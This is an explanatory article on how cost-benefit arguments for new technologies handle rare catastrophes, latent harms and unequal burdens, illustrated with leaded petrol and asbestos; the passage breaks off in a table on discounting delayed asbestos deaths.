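# Cost-benefit arguments for new technologies and the risk of rare catastrophe

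## What a net-benefit argument adds up, and how a rare disaster drops out of it

A net-benefit argument is a case for going ahead with a new technology on the grounds that its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. Governments use a formal version to choose between public projects and to review regulations. Companies use looser versions to defend their products, and most people reason in a similar way when they agree to an operation or get into a car. People have disputed the accuracy of such sums in debates over leaded petrol, asbestos, CFCs (refrigerant gases that thin the ozone layer), climate change, particle colliders, genetically modified crops and advanced AI.

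A net-benefit argument is attractive because almost every useful technology hurts someone. Banning all harm would have ruled out railways and anaesthetics, while considering only benefits would allow any useful technology, however harmful. The argument is weakest when a disaster is both very rare and very large. Such a disaster may account for most of the expected harm, even though it may never have happened in the years used to estimate that harm. Economists call the risk from rare, extreme outcomes "tail risk", because these outcomes lie at the far end, or tail, of the range of possibilities. Economists, lawyers and statisticians disagree about whether tail risk defeats net-benefit arguments in general or only careless ones.

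### Expected value, cost-benefit analysis and the compensation test

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin flip that wins 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 3 (half of 10 minus half of 4). A single play can't yield 3, because the expected value is an average over possible outcomes. The average result of repeated play approaches this value only when there are enough plays for the rarer outcomes to occur about as often as their probabilities imply.

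Cost-benefit analysis is the formal method of pricing all the effects of a choice and comparing the totals. Under the *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, officials list the social costs and benefits of each option over its lifetime, price them where they can and adjust for inflation. They then discount the figures, giving effects less weight the further ahead they lie. The discount rate is 3.5% a year for the first thirty years and lower after that. Benefits minus costs gives the "net present social value". Officials include effects that are hard to price, such as national security, in their advice as quantities or in words, and the guidance warns them against deciding on the money figure alone.

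Analysts count deaths in the sum by valuing small risks of dying. If people will pay $6.30 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, a million such payments make $6.3 million, the "value of a statistical life". Heinzerling and Ackerman attacked this practice in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), when $6.3 million was the American figure. They asked why a small chance of losing a life should have a price if the life itself has none. Analysts reply that they are pricing the risk, not any particular person's life. This reply is most persuasive for small risks spread over many people, and much less so for a risk that everyone dies together.

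Adding up money across a population needs a separate justification, because a gain to one person does not cancel a loss to another. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave the usual justification in 1939. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) judged a reform by whether its gains would be enough to compensate everyone it harmed and still leave a net advantage. The winners do not actually have to compensate anyone for the reform to pass. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper for British consumers and cost landowners money. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question on which economists had no special standing. Hicks wrote that economic progress had left behind "a roll of victims", whom reformers had usually not compensated.

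The compensation test also has a logical flaw, which the entry on *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change raises the supply of one good and lowers that of another, the winners from the change may be able to compensate the losers, and the winners from reversing it may be able to do the same, in which case the test approves both the change and its reversal. The contradiction disappears if relative prices stay fixed, as cost-benefit studies normally assume. That assumption is harmless for a bypass or a bridge, but much less safe for a technology that reshapes an economy or a disaster that wrecks one.

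### Twenty good years

Suppose a hypothetical technology brings benefits worth 1 billion a year, in any currency, and does 0.2 billion a year of ordinary harm through accidents, pollution and the like. It also carries a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that costs 2,000 billion. The expected loss from the disaster is 0.1% of 2,000 billion, or 2 billion a year. Including the disaster, the net benefit is 1 − 0.2 − 2 = −1.2 billion a year, so on a net-benefit argument the technology should not go ahead.

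Now suppose the technology has run for twenty years and an analyst estimates its value from the record. The chance that no disaster has happened is 0.999 to the twentieth power, or about 98%. In that case, every year in the record has a balance of plus 0.8 billion. In nearly all the remaining cases there has been one disaster, and the average is about minus 99 billion a year. No twenty-year record can yield an average near the true figure of minus 1.2 billion.

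The clean record is also very weak evidence of safety. A harmless technology would certainly have twenty clean years, and the dangerous one has them 98% of the time, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up only about 50.5% confident that the technology is harmless. At the usual 95% confidence level, twenty clean years rule out only yearly disaster probabilities above about 14%. The technology breaks even at a yearly probability of 0.04%, which is 0.8 billion divided by 2,000 billion, and it would take about 7,500 clean years to push the limit below that by observation alone.

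Looking at many technologies together makes the risk a little easier to see. If fifty technologies like the invented one ran independently for twenty years, about forty-nine would have no disaster, and each would have a case for continuing that looked good. The expected totals for the group would be 800 billion in ordinary net gains and one disaster costing 2,000 billion. If a technology had its disaster in year twenty, its winners would have gained about 16 billion by then. They would need 2,500 years of such gains to be able to compensate the losers fully, as the compensation test requires.

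Even an honest analyst can leave the disaster out. In British practice the "central estimate" of a cost or benefit is its most likely value, and the most likely annual result here is plus 0.8 billion, which excludes the disaster. Analysts may add a P90 value, the level that costs stay below in nine cases out of ten, but the disaster lies far beyond that and would lie beyond a P99 value too. The UK government acknowledges that such measures "often do not adequately capture these risks" and asks officials to consider rare, extreme costs in proportion. It also permits an expected value as the central estimate, which would include the disaster if someone has thought of it and can give it a probability. The standard period for appraising a regulation is ten years, over which the invented disaster has a 1% chance of occurring.

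The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting includes 1.0% a year in the discount rate for catastrophic risk, meaning events such as natural disasters with no direct connection to the project. This allowance reduces the weight given to all future costs and benefits, including the harm from any disaster that the project itself might cause.

### Heavy tails and why averages mislead

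The invented technology has only one size of disaster. Most real hazards produce losses of every size, and it matters how quickly the larger ones become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes become rare so slowly that a few of them can dominate the average. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a stricter definition, under which a tail is fat if the probability of extreme outcomes falls towards zero more slowly than exponentially. By that definition the invented technology has a thin tail, since its losses stop at 2,000 billion. A short record still misses its disaster, so past experience can be misleading even when the tail is thin.

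The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012) uses a form in which the smallest loss is 1 and the probability that a loss exceeds x is 1/x^a. The larger the exponent a, the faster the tail thins. Losses above 100 are a tenth as likely as losses above 10 when a is 1, and a thousandth as likely when a is 3.

The mean loss is a/(a − 1). It grows without limit as the exponent a falls towards 1, and at 1 or below there is no finite mean. The variance, the usual measure of spread and the basis of ordinary margins of error, exists only if a is above 2. The worst fraction q of losses lies above a threshold t = q^(−1/a). Losses above t contribute a share t^(1 − a) of the mean, so the worst fraction q contributes a share q^(1 − 1/a).

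| Exponent | Mean loss | Losses smaller than the mean | Share of the mean from the worst 1% | Share from the worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 93% | 66% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 81% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 70% | 5% | 0.2% |

When the exponent is 3, an analyst who ignores the worst 1% of outcomes leaves out about 5% of the mean, an error smaller than many others in the sum. When it is 1.1, ignoring them leaves out about 66%, and even the worst 0.01% of outcomes account for 43% of the mean. According to Weitzman, cost-benefit analysis has mostly dealt with known, thin-tailed risks, for which an analyst can cut off the calculation somewhere and know that the remainder hardly matters. The analyst cannot be sure of that when the tail is fat.

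Sample averages are unreliable for the same reason. At an exponent of 1.1, half of all losses are below 1.9, while the mean is 11. A modest sample usually contains none of the giant losses, so its average is too low, but occasionally it contains one and the average is far too high. More data reduce the error very slowly.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies this to war, using conflicts with more than 10,000 victims. The fitted exponent is about 0.53, so the mean would be infinite if losses had no ceiling, but they cannot exceed the human population. The estimated true mean is about 31 million victims, against a sample average of about 9 million, and the ratio stays between three and four with other cut-offs for a large conflict. About 96% of these conflicts are smaller than the mean. The book acknowledges that the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is enough to show that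 the sample average is unreliable. It suggests estimating the exponent first and calculating the mean from that, because estimates of the exponent stabilize with much less data than the average does. This method still assumes that the largest losses follow the same curve as those on record, and Weitzman doubts that experience alone can ever establish the probabilities of the most extreme events.

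A loss record can also go out of date. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examine insurance for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months and that the worst incidents appear to be growing more severe. An insurer that waits for claims data before setting a price will therefore have data about older systems. Three suppliers of the underlying models also account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one supplier's model could affect many policyholders at once.

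### Five things that can go missing

People often use "tail risk" for any harm that a calculation left out. We can distinguish five such omissions by making small changes to the invented technology, and they call for different remedies.

The technology as first described carries a small chance of an extreme loss. This is the only one of the five that is tail risk in the strict sense. The disaster's form and probability are known. It is missing from the record because it seldom happens, but multiplying the loss by its probability includes it in the total.

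An irreversible loss, one that later action cannot undo at any acceptable cost, may be quite likely. Suppose there is no risk of disaster, the benefit is 1 billion a year, and the ordinary harm is equally likely to be 0.2 billion or 1.6 billion a year. The average harm is 0.9 billion, so the expected balance is plus 0.1 billion a year, and an irreversible launch is worth 2 billion over twenty years. Now suppose a free one-year study would show which harm figure is right. Waiting for the study, and launching only if the harm is the lower figure, is worth half of nineteen years at 0.8 billion, or 7.6 billion. The extra 5.6 billion is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. If the launch were reversible and a year of use gave the same information, launching at once would be worth 7.7 billion and there would be no reason to wait.

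Latent harm appears long after exposure, and it can be certain to occur. Suppose that each year's use causes 1.5 billion of illness thirty years later. Without discounting, the balance is minus 0.7 billion a year, yet a twenty-year record would never show this harm. Studying more users would improve the odds of catching a rare event, but catching this harm requires a longer record or knowledge of how the illness develops. The discount rate can then determine whether the balance is positive or negative. At the British standard rate of 3.5%, a harm thirty years away counts for about 36% of its size, which makes this balance positive. At the 1.5% rate that the UK government prescribes for effects on life and health, it counts for about 64%, and the balance stays negative.

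If nobody has identified how a harm would come about, the sum leaves it out. A related difficulty arises when people can describe a danger but have no sound basis for giving it a probability. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, argues that agencies tend to sideline such dangers because they want to be rigorous. He adds that when two available models of a danger disagree completely, the likeliest explanation is that nobody understands the danger, and the truth may resemble neither model. One decision rule he surveys takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected results across the models. If one model puts the net benefit of the invented technology at plus 0.8 billion and another puts it at minus 1.2 billion, the rule rejects the technology once the worse model has more than 40% of the weight. Choosing the weight means deciding how cautious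 to be, which can't be settled with data.

Circular A-4, the US federal guidance issued in 2003, recommended using scenarios for unquantifiable risks, but Farber complained that it gave agencies no help in building them. The Office of Management and Budget issued a new version in 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

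Unlike the other omissions, failing to show that a harm is concentrated on a few people may leave the total correct. Suppose, again without the disaster, that the benefit of 1 billion goes to 50 million people, at 20 each, and the harm of 0.2 billion falls on 2,000 households, at 100,000 each. The balance is plus 0.8 billion, which does not show the losses of the 2,000 households. The UK government allows analysts to weight losses by income, using the national median income divided by the group's, raised to the power 1.3. If the households have half the national median income, their losses count about two and a half times over, and the balance is still positive. It turns negative only if their income is less than about 29% of the national median.

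The complaint is about choice as well as income. Heinzerling and Ackerman point out that a day's skiing, a day's construction work and about twenty litres of water with arsenic at the old American limit carried roughly the same risk of death. Skiers choose their risk and builders partly choose theirs, but nobody chose the arsenic. Hicks thought there was probably a decisive case against compensating people who lose from inventions, because they should have allowed for the risk. That argument has some force when the loser is a firm whose rival builds a better machine, but none when the losers had no way of knowing about the danger.

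### The case for a complete sum

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that the fault in the invented example lay in what the analyst left out, and that adding up is how anyone would discover it. The incomplete calculation gave plus 0.8 billion, and the complete one, using the same method, gave minus 1.2 billion. In a real case, the American judge Richard Posner made a cost-benefit estimate for a particle collider on Long Island and entered human extinction as a cost of $600 trillion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) gives his result as a net benefit of minus $100 million and criticises the estimate as fragile. That is a fair complaint about his inputs, but the defenders are still right that a sum including extinction can come out against a technology.

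A complete sum also guards against too much fear. If the yearly chance of the invented disaster were 0.01%, its expected cost would be 0.2 billion and the balance would be plus 0.6 billion. A ban on every technology that could conceivably cause a catastrophe would give up that gain. Misdirected caution can also lead to deaths. Heinzerling and Ackerman, who are critics of cost-benefit analysis, report a study that concluded the United States could save as many as 60,000 more lives a year, at no extra cost, by moving money from its most expensive safety measures to its cheapest. They doubt the study's evidence. The government had never proposed the pollution controls that they reprint from the underlying data.

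*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on collider safety, raises the defenders' objection to its own reasoning, that no risk is worth taking without some benefit, so assessing the risk alone can't settle whether to take it. The paper largely accepts this, but adds that a benefit, however large, cannot make a risk negligible, only worth running. Anyone who claims the risk is worth running has to state the size of both the risk and the benefit.

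A cost-benefit analysis can also include a margin of safety against catastrophe beyond the expected monetary loss, much as people pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire. Farber cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the idea of such a margin, whose size would depend on what it costs.

The defence is right about the logic, which leaves the inputs in dispute. For the invented technology, the result depends on the 0.1% figure, which twenty years of operation cannot establish. That figure would have to come from an understanding of how the disaster could happen, from tests, or from the history of similar technologies. Some critics go further and deny that a usable sum always exists. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions in which the expected loss has no finite value, and *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*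 (2014) treats the harm from ruin, a loss that allows no recovery, as effectively infinite.

Much therefore depends on the particular technology and on what people could have known when they decided. Four questions bring that out:

1. What did the sum show, or what would it have shown if anyone had made it?
2. What did it leave out?
3. Was the omission a tail risk in the strict sense, or was it an irreversible loss, a latent harm, an unknown mechanism or a harm to a few?
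4. Would a better sum, made with the evidence of the time, have led to a better decision?

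## Leaded petrol: a product approved before its main harm could be measured

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid added to petrol to stop it from burning too fast inside an engine. Leaded petrol first went on sale in the United States in February 1923, and by the early 1970s almost all petrol sold there was leaded. The makers of tetraethyl lead defended it in 1925 at a conference of doctors, officials and trade unionists. The government published the transcript, so we can compare the benefits and harms the makers had in mind with what later research found.

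### Engine knock, lead and alcohol

Charles Kettering of General Motors explained the engineering at that conference (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark. Cars of the time used only about 5% of the energy in petrol, so there was a lot to gain. But when engineers raised the compression, the engine "knocked" at full load, meaning the mixture burned some sixty or seventy times faster than normal. Knock could damage the engine and made drivers think something was wrong.

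Thomas Midgley, who worked for Kettering and later developed the CFC refrigerants, tried one additive after another and found that iodine worked. In December 1921, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021), his laboratory found that tetraethyl lead also worked, and that three cubic centimetres per gallon were enough.

Ethanol was another remedy. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013), which includes a history of the alternatives by Bill Kovarik, describes how Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis in October 1921 on petrol containing 30% ethanol. He praised the fuel to his fellow engineers but said that ethanol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. According to *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2005), Midgley put ethanol aside because anyone could distil it,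 whereas a company could patent a lead additive. By April 1925, when their company had invested in lead, Kettering and Midgley were saying that no other known material would do the job. In US government tests in 1933, petrol with 20% ethanol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

The benefit of adding lead to petrol depends on whether there is an alternative. It includes everything that high-compression engines make possible if lead is the only cure for knock, but only the money saved if ethanol also works. With alcohol at two dollars a gallon, the saving would have been large, but in the 1930s an American ethanol blend sold at the same price as leaded petrol and cost dealers a penny more to handle.

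Making tetraethyl lead killed people from the start. Pierre du Pont, who chaired General Motors, described it in a 1922 letter as "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin". In late October 1924, 5 of the 49 men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how reporters uncovered more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at a DuPont plant in the same state. Workers there called it the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. About fifteen men died in all. Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, but he blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters.

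Government scientists had raised the separate question of exhaust fumes early. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. One of the service's directors objected that an investigation might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the manufacturers about the risk, Midgley replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to be almost free of lead. General Motors then paid for the Bureau of Mines to run animal experiments. The contract later required the bureau to get approval for any paper before publication from the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive.

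### The 1925 conference

The Surgeon General's conference met in Washington for one day, 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation made the fullest case for the fuel. He said that industrial civilisation depended on cars and oil, and that the President had just appointed a committee on saving petroleum. After ten years of research, he said, the companies had "this apparent gift of God", a cheap additive that would let a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50% further, and eventually 100% further if the engineers were right. Howard argued that the health officials only had to decide whether the fuel was a hazard, while the companies also had to consider what the country would lose without it and could not act on "a remote probability". He said the development should be stopped only if there was proof, not because of fears.

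This net-benefit argument included the benefit on the basis of engineers' forecasts but excluded the harm until someone had proved it. Others at the conference reasoned similarly. A naval officer said the hazard in aircraft was small compared with that of fire or crashes. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, argued that 27 months of public use should have been long enough for some poisonings to appear.

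Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, answered that the additive "was not a gift of God" when it killed eleven men and poisoned 149. Alice Hamilton, a leading American authority on lead, accepted that managers might control conditions in a factory but asked how anyone could control them across a whole country. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson replied to Howard that the company had asked him to investigate the fuel in March 1922, but had dropped the matter after he and other scientists said they would do so only if they could work free of dictation. He thought the company should stop selling the fuel until someone had investigated it.

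Most of the health officials wanted more study before any ban. One from Pennsylvania pointed out that if sales stopped, investigators would have no exposed garage workers to examine. Some evidence about a product does come only from its use, but relying on that evidence makes the public the test group, and the value of the test depends on how well investigators follow up.

### Seven months and 252 men

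The Ethyl Corporation had suspended sales that May, after distributors had sold about 300 million gallons. The Surgeon General appointed seven scientists to report by January. Their investigators examined 252 men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati.

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Chauffeurs using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Chauffeurs using leaded petrol, over two years | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
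| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers in two factories with serious exposure to lead dust | 61 |

The investigators found some extra lead in the bodies of men whose jobs exposed them to the fuel, but no illness they could attribute to it. In January 1926 the committee concluded in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use. One of the signatories, David Edsall of Harvard, had told the conference the previous May that the evidence clearly showed a hazard.

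The committee wrote in its report that it had studied few people for a short time, and that wider use might create conditions very different from those it had seen. It added that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It asked Congress to pay for continued research and said that the investigation must not lapse. Kovarik reports in *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* that many committee members privately thought the study "half baked".

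Only 134 of the men the committee examined worked with leaded petrol outside the lead factories. Finding no illness among 134 people rules out only rates above about 2.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A disease that struck one such worker in a hundred could easily have gone undetected. Examining more men would have made such a disease easier to detect, but the greatest damage turned out to be to children's brains, and the committee tested no children.

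### The Kehoe rule

The Public Health Service recommended limiting the additive to three cubic centimetres per gallon, which the Ethyl Corporation readily accepted, and sales resumed. The public research never happened. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical director, wrote that the industry should pay for further studies, under the service's supervision, because there was no sign of immediate danger. For about the next forty years, nearly all research on the additive was done by the companies or by scientists they funded. Kehoe ran the main laboratory, which had started with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors.

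Kehoe defended the principle that a product may stay on sale until someone proves that it does harm, which the journalist Jamie Kitman later named the "Kehoe rule". Henderson had wanted makers to prove such a substance harmless before anyone introduced it for general use. Applied strictly, Henderson's rule would stop almost any new chemical, since nobody can prove that a chemical is completely harmless. Kehoe's rule works tolerably well when independent people are looking for harm and the harm is easy to recognise. Neither condition held for leaded petrol, because the producers paid for the research and the effects of small doses of lead, such as slower learning or higher blood pressure, are common complaints with many causes.

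Kehoe also compared men who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body and could not be very harmful at such levels. His critics pointed out that the second group was breathing the same air. If both groups are exposed, comparing them shows only the effect of the difference in exposure and misses any harm they share. Kehoe then looked for unexposed people in a remote Mexican farming village and found lead there as well, but the villagers were eating from dishes with lead glazes.

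The geochemist Clair Patterson undermined this argument almost by accident. To work out the age of the Earth, he had to measure traces of lead very precisely, and his measurements of ocean sediments and archaeological material showed that modern people carried far more lead than pre-industrial people. He published the comparison in 1965, showing that the level Kehoe called "normal" came from a population already contaminated with lead.

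That left open whether the extra lead did any harm. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the history with Gee decades later, measured lead in children's teeth and reported in 1979 that children with more lead did worse in class and on tests, including IQ tests. Researchers with industry funding accused him of scientific misconduct, and an inquiry cleared him. The government had already acted before the study appeared, but the study gave regulators a way to estimate how much damage a given amount of lead would do.

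### Regulation without a measured benefit

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if it would endanger public health or impair the devices that cleaned a car's exhaust. Lead clearly met the second condition because it ruins the platinum in a catalytic converter, so new cars needed unleaded petrol. The evidence on health was weaker. In early 1973 the agency conceded that its studies did not conclusively prove that airborne lead by itself was a public health problem.

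The EPA issued the health rule anyway, in December 1973. Petrol then contained an average of 2.4 grams of lead per gallon. Large refineries had to cut this by about 80%, to 0.5 grams, by 1979, and small ones by 1982. The agency said it had not quantified the benefits. It had concluded that lead in air and dust added to excessive exposure in cities, and that preventing this was prudent and not unreasonably costly. The projected cost was less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

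The Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove that leaded petrol had already harmed people. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without proof of actual injury. The decision ended the Kehoe rule in American law on fuel additives and became a landmark for precautionary regulation generally.

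The rule helped produce the proof that the companies had demanded. A national health survey collected blood samples between 1976 and 1980, while refineries were removing lead, and children's blood lead fell along with the lead in petrol. Economists could then use this result and Needleman's findings to estimate the value of each further cut.

They did so after a political scare. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed delaying the limits for small refineries and invited comments on relaxing those for large ones. After a public outcry the EPA tightened the rules instead. A new leadership then ordered a cost-benefit analysis of removing most of what was left, and in 1985 the agency cut the limit by about 90%, from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. (The 1.1 grams come from a new method of calculation and correspond to 0.5 under the old one.)

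The EPA's *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985) put the cost to refiners in 1986 at $608 million and the benefits at $7.8 billion, in 1983 dollars. About $5.9 billion of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in men, which meant fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths. This was the newest and most disputable item, but the benefits were still about three times the cost without it. Savings on children's medical care and remedial schooling accounted for only $600 million. This was less than the savings on car maintenance, which arose because leaded petrol corrodes engines and exhaust systems. The analysis did not assign a monetary value to most of the harm a lower IQ does to a child.

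### Would a cost-benefit test have blocked the 1973 rule?

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis often cite the 1985 decision as evidence that the method can favour regulation. Ackerman and colleagues, two of whom wrote the attack on pricing lives described earlier, accept that the analysis was useful and well founded. But they point out that it needed data on how blood lead changed when petrol contained less lead, and those data existed because the EPA had acted in 1973 without a cost-benefit analysis. They argue that if the law had required a favourable analysis first, officials would have had no figures for the benefits, the rule would have failed, and "we might still be waiting now".

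Alan Carlin, an EPA economist, replied in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). He had a personal stake, since the article he was answering also criticised his 1960s study of dams in the Grand Canyon. Carlin wrote that nobody can know how a 1973 analysis would have come out, and that analysts could have used reasonable assumptions or other data, or described the benefits in words. He added that the first 80% of a pollutant is normally cheaper to remove than the last part, so an analysis of the 1973 rule using present knowledge would almost certainly be favourable. A poor result would not have stopped the rule anyway, because the Clean Air Act generally does not let the agency base its decisions on economic efficiency. In Carlin's view, officials may still make an "economic leap of faith", but the public should know when they are doing so.

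With hindsight, Carlin is almost certainly right about the economics. The 1973 rule removed roughly four times as much lead from each gallon as the 1985 rule did. Americans were burning about 100 billion gallons a year, so at a tenth of a cent per gallon the 1973 rule cost about $100 million a year. That is less than half the cost of the 1985 rule, even after adjusting for inflation.

An analyst in 1973 could have used the same figure to work out how large the benefit needed to be, instead of estimating the benefit itself. It needed to be worth about 50 cents a year for each American. The EPA did not know how many IQ points were at stake, but it had reason to think that city children were absorbing too much of a known poison, and few people would have said that preventing this was worth less than that. This break-even test could well have supported the rule, although industry would have disputed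 the cost estimate.

Carlin's legal point, that existing law did not make a favourable analysis a condition of regulating, is weaker. Ackerman and colleagues were objecting to proposals that would add this condition. Under a binding test that counted only quantified benefits, the 1973 rule would have had a known cost and a benefit of zero, so their claim holds for that version of the requirement.

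They probably overstate what would have followed. Cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol whatever the EPA decided about health, so the average amount of lead in petrol would have fallen as people replaced their cars. Blood surveys would have detected some of that fall. The evidence would have come later and been less clear, and children would have breathed more lead in the meantime.

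### A small loss to nearly everyone

Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021. Estimates of the damage have grown as researchers have found effects at lower doses. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, chiefly from petrol. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, estimate that lead from all sources caused about 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019 (range roughly 2.3 to 8.3 million). Petrol's exact share of those deaths is unknown because paint, cookware and battery recycling also expose people to lead.

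Howard's central mistake in his calculation was to call the danger a remote probability. The American figure works out at about 2.6 IQ points lost per person. The total is enormous because nearly everyone was exposed, and it would have been much the same if the worst-affected 1% had escaped harm. Leaded petrol was therefore a case of latent but fairly certain harm, and a margin of safety against rare disasters would have been designed for a different kind of risk.

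A better cost-benefit analysis was partly possible in 1925. Nobody could have measured the damage to children's intelligence, but doctors knew that lead builds up in the body, and engineers knew that ethanol also stopped knock. Comparing lead with ethanol would have reduced lead's apparent benefit, so there would have been less to lose by waiting for longer studies. The value of waiting also shrank every year, because the fuel became harder to withdraw as manufacturers designed more engines around it. Henderson told the conference that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

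## Asbestos: delayed deaths, discounting and who bears the harm

Asbestos did most of its harm to people who worked with it and to relatives who breathed the dust from their clothes, whereas leaded petrol slightly harmed nearly everyone. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and most solvents, and twentieth-century industry used it in buildings, ships, pipes and brakes. It causes lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is nearly always fatal. These diseases usually take decades to appear, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to a death thirty years away.

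### The case for asbestos

Asbestos was cheap, and manufacturers could weave it, spray it or mix it into cement. Theatres hung asbestos curtains to keep a stage fire away from the audience. Shipyards and power stations wrapped boilers and steam pipes in it, which saved fuel and prevented burns and fires. Water companies bought asbestos-cement pipe because it was strong and did not corrode. Nobody can easily count the people who survived because a fire did not spread, but treating their number as zero would understate the benefits of asbestos.

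Asbestos worked well in brake linings, which have to keep working when they are very hot. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), which ruled on an American asbestos ban, the EPA expected that banning asbestos in brakes and similar products would save about 102 lives over thirteen years. About 40,000 Americans a year were then dying on the roads, or some 520,000 over thirteen years. By a rough calculation, inferior brakes would have cancelled the whole benefit if they had added one road death for every 5,000. The EPA had commissioned an engineering study, and one of its authors testified that extra skidding accidents would probably outweigh any gain in health. The study itself said only that more research was necessary.

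By then the industry no longer denied that asbestos dust was dangerous, but argued that manufacturers could bind the fibres safely into products and control the dust. The pipe maker CertainTeed (1991) sent its staff a statement in which a trade association called this "the controlled and safe use of asbestos". The association added that substitutes might also be hazardous and that regulators often watched them less closely.

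### Warnings, cohort studies and a delay of decades

Officials had known about the dust for much longer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, who reported in 1898 that a microscope showed the "sharp glass-like jagged nature of the particles" and that the dust had been found harmful wherever it hung in the air of a room in any quantity. In 1930 two other British inspectors, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined. Britain then brought in dust controls for some factory processes.

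Cohort studies, which follow a group of people and compare their deaths with the number expected from national rates, later established the cancer risk. In 1955 Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of a British asbestos factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, against an expected 0.8. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues reported on 632 insulation workers in New York and New Jersey who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, against an expected 6.6. These men had installed finished asbestos products rather than worked in the factories, which made it harder to argue that better factory ventilation would solve the problem.

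About one in ten of the men in Doll's study died of lung cancer, so such deaths were not rare. The danger was easy to miss because asbestos diseases can take ten to forty years to develop. A factory that opened in 1920 with a young workforce could have recorded almost no cancers by 1935. Kazan-Allen, in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how officials repeatedly treated the lack of evidence during this delay as evidence that asbestos was safe.

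Asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain by the late 1990s. One forecast from that time was for 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023), a legal history of the American ban, gives a low estimate of 300,000 American deaths over the twentieth century and a recent estimate of more than 40,000 a year.

### What discounting does to a delayed death

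An analyst discounts a future loss by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss. The table shows the present value, in millions, of one death when the analyst values a life at 10 million.

| Years until death | 3% a year | 7% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
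| 40 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

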